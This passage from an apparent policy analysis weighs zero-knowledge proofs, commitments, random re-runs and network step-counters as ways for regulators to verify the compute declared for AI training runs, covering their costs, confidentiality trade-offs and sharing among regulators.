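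Other methods are faster on small models. *zkDL* (2023) reports less than a second per step for a different network with 10 million parameters. For frontier models, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimate by Baker and colleagues that proving training would take about 500,000 times as much work as doing it. At that rate, the 64-day run would take almost 88,000 years to prove on the same cluster. The new design avoids most of this work by sampling, and by having ordinary chips repeat the calculation while the proof program only checks the results.

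Earlier systems also prove a slightly different calculation from the one the chips performed, because their proofs require whole numbers and the model's rounded decimals must be converted first. A regulator may accept this discrepancy for a single answer from a model, but small differences accumulate over a long training run.

Proofs of complete training steps were still slow in November 2026. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, measured a system that proves fine-tuning of a small add-on to a fixed model. For a model with 7 billion parameters, proving one step took 38 to 253 seconds, depending on the length of the text, or 5,000 to 11,000 times as long as the step itself. They also made four software changes to a program that proves a model's answers, but its total time fell only from 29.1 to 29.0 seconds. They caution that this doesn't show how much further software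 could cut the time, but it suggests that few easy speedups are left.

Proofs that a particular model produced a particular answer are much more advanced than proofs of training. In their review, Xia and colleagues list one company's system that proves the output of a 31-billion-parameter model at 53 tokens per second on a single chip. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) had already applied such proofs, though slowly, to DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model, so that architecture is not an obstacle in principle. These proofs could help a regulator detect model substitution, but they don't show how many FLOP the training took. Training is harder to prove, according to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), because it runs for a long time, carries its state from one step to the next and often involves randomness.

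Some researchers therefore no longer try to prove the training process. In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the developer commits to its finished weights before an auditor chooses the test questions, then proves the model's score. Proving the main operations took 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters. *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) also avoids proving every step. A regulator could use *zkLLMPoT* to check a safety score but not a compute figure, because the proof would be equally valid for a model trained with twice the declared compute.

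The most relevant advance for the June proposal is theoretical. *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a proof method in which the prover and the verifier may both round their numbers. The verifier accepts a result within a small distance Δ₀ of the exact answer and almost certainly rejects one that is more than a larger distance Δ away. The method limits rounding errors by representing the steps of the calculation as points on a circle in the complex plane. The paper also gives a zero-knowledge version.

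A shortcut of this kind could replace the 4,605 samples per table. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think that would reduce their proof's largest source of overhead by a factor of 10 to 100. But Das and colleagues prove that a result is close to the exact answer, whereas the June design requires a bit-for-bit match with the chip's rounded result. Das and colleagues' method handles additions and multiplications, and they haven't tried it on a language model.

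### The design without the zero-knowledge layer

A domestic regulator could keep most of the June design but leave out the proof program. After freezing the records and revealing its random number, it would have the developer open the chosen records to officials in a secure room. The officials would compare these records with the fingerprints and re-run the calculation. They would see the data and weights but be legally required to keep them confidential.

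Checking training is much faster when the checker can be trusted. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) compares Kaizen with a method in which a trusted auditor repeats the training. The auditor's method took about six seconds per step, 220 times faster than Kaizen's 22 minutes.

In the June estimates, however, the proofs cost only about 0.3% of the training budget, so leaving them out would save little money directly. The regulator would mainly save time and avoid technical risk. It could start collecting commitments and drawing random samples now. A proof of the backward half of training would not be available until 2029 at the earliest, and may be impossible at an acceptable cost.

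Leaving out the proofs could also remove most of the largest cost, which is exact repeatability. The proof program requires every bit to match, while officials who re-run a segment can accept small rounding differences. If the same percentages held, exact repeatability would cost a developer near the threshold about $110,000 to $570,000 on a $7 million run.

The commitments are worth the effort because a regulator cannot use its legal powers to establish afterwards that a record is as old as the developer says. A regulator that re-runs samples needs far fewer commitments than the June design, which fingerprints six results per layer at every step so that the developer can prove single operations. Fingerprints of the data, the settings and each checkpoint would be enough.

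Domestic regulators would be most tempted to drop the independent witness, because it means installing equipment, but re-running steps can't replace it. Total compute is the number of steps multiplied by the work in each. A re-run shows how much work one recorded step took, and a network device shows how many steps there were. If the developer in the earlier example recorded 395,000 steps but the device counted 750,000, the regulator would see the discrepancy without any cryptography.

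Counting is also much easier than what the device must do in the June design. To fingerprint all traffic, it would have to keep up with at least 400 gigabits per second, and the regulator would need a reliable way to match the messages with the model's calculations. Both are among the 13 open problems. Baker and colleagues add that tapping all communication between chips would require redesigned hardware close to the chips. But in common setups, every server exchanges messages with others at every step, so simple counters on a few servers chosen by the regulator would probably be enough.

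Trusted hardware encrypts the traffic between chips, so a network tap can't read the messages unless the developer shares the key, although it could probably still count them. In the EU, the developer would also have to agree to the tap being installed. If the developer rents its chips, the cloud company could take the readings on its own network instead.

An experiment in *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, September 2026) supports this simpler approach. It combined commitments with random re-runs on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. At every step, the software multiplies the weights by a fixed set of numbers and takes a fingerprint of the result. A false update must either change this fingerprint or alter many weights at once, which makes a random re-run more likely to expose it. In the reference run with the largest model, the system increased training time by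 at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%.

Liu and Sharma have to assume that the trainer can't tamper with a scrambled program running on the trainer's own machine. This assumption is a weak point if strangers need to rely on the result. A regulator could run the program on its own device, or require developers to give it the fingerprints as training proceeds.

Human access also lets people notice mistakes in the checking software. Xia and colleagues found that one version of a proof program for language models did not tie the values of the weights to the claim, so somebody could change the weights and the proof would still pass. They describe this as a limitation of the code, but a regulator that saw only proofs that passed would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

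### When the proof is worth adding

A leak could cost a developer far more than the proofs would. Suppose losing its weights or training methods would cost it $1 billion. At the estimated $326,000, the proofs would pay for themselves if they lowered the chance of a leak by about 0.03 percentage points. A small office that holds secrets from every major developer is an obvious target for thieves, and an official who has read a company's data-filtering code may later work for a rival.

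A zero-knowledge proof offers less benefit if officials examine the records on the developer's premises and take no copies away. The Commission can also demand documents on the architecture, and once it has them, hiding the architecture inside a proof achieves little. The argument for a proof is much stronger when officials would otherwise have to copy weights or data to rented chips elsewhere, as the Commission might if a developer refused to let officials re-run samples on its site.

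Foreign developers may doubt a regulator's promise of confidentiality. A Chinese company that sells its model in Europe could fear that officials will pass its methods to a competitor or an intelligence service, and its own government might forbid it to disclose those methods. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues call this problem between states a "transparency-security tradeoff", in which a state believes that proving its compliance would make it less secure. The Commission could keep the model off the market, but a zero-knowledge proof might show whether its training crossed the compute threshold without a confrontation.

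The proof would still need a witness, and this is the harder problem for developers that won't show their data to European officials. Such a developer is unlikely to let those officials attach a device to its network in Shenzhen. A network card that signs its own records might be more acceptable, but only a handful of companies make such cards, and the developer and the regulator would both have to trust the manufacturer.

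A more practical reason to use a zero-knowledge proof is that several regulators can share it. If regulators in Brussels, California and Illinois each wanted to check the same run, the developer would have to open its records three times or persuade two of them to rely on the third. With a short proof, each regulator could check the claim independently without receiving any secrets. The developer could use the same running total to prove that the run stayed under both 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, but the regulators would first have to agree on what counts as training compute. They could instead accept a joint inspection report, which is cheaper but requires them to trust the inspectors.

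Confidential inspections are least useful to people outside government. If the Commission examines a developer's records and announces that the compute figure is correct, customers, researchers and rival companies have to trust it. A public proof would let them check the developer and, to some extent, the regulator, which matters if they suspect an understaffed or politically cautious office of being lenient. Xia and colleagues give public verifiability as one of the two main reasons to prefer proofs to trusted hardware and re-runs.

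Outsiders would still have to trust that the regulator's network device recorded the traffic accurately, and that the regulator did not tell the developer in advance which steps it would check. The regulator could let an independent body install or inspect the device. To guard against advance disclosure, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues let the random number come from a public source under a rule fixed beforehand.

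A regulator can prepare for such proofs by specifying the fingerprint format now. The June design uses a special kind called Poseidon for the developer's records, because checking the more common SHA-256 inside a proof takes about 100 times as much work. Developers who deposit Merkle roots in a suitable format can show officials the chosen records today and answer the same kind of challenge with a proof once the technology is ready.
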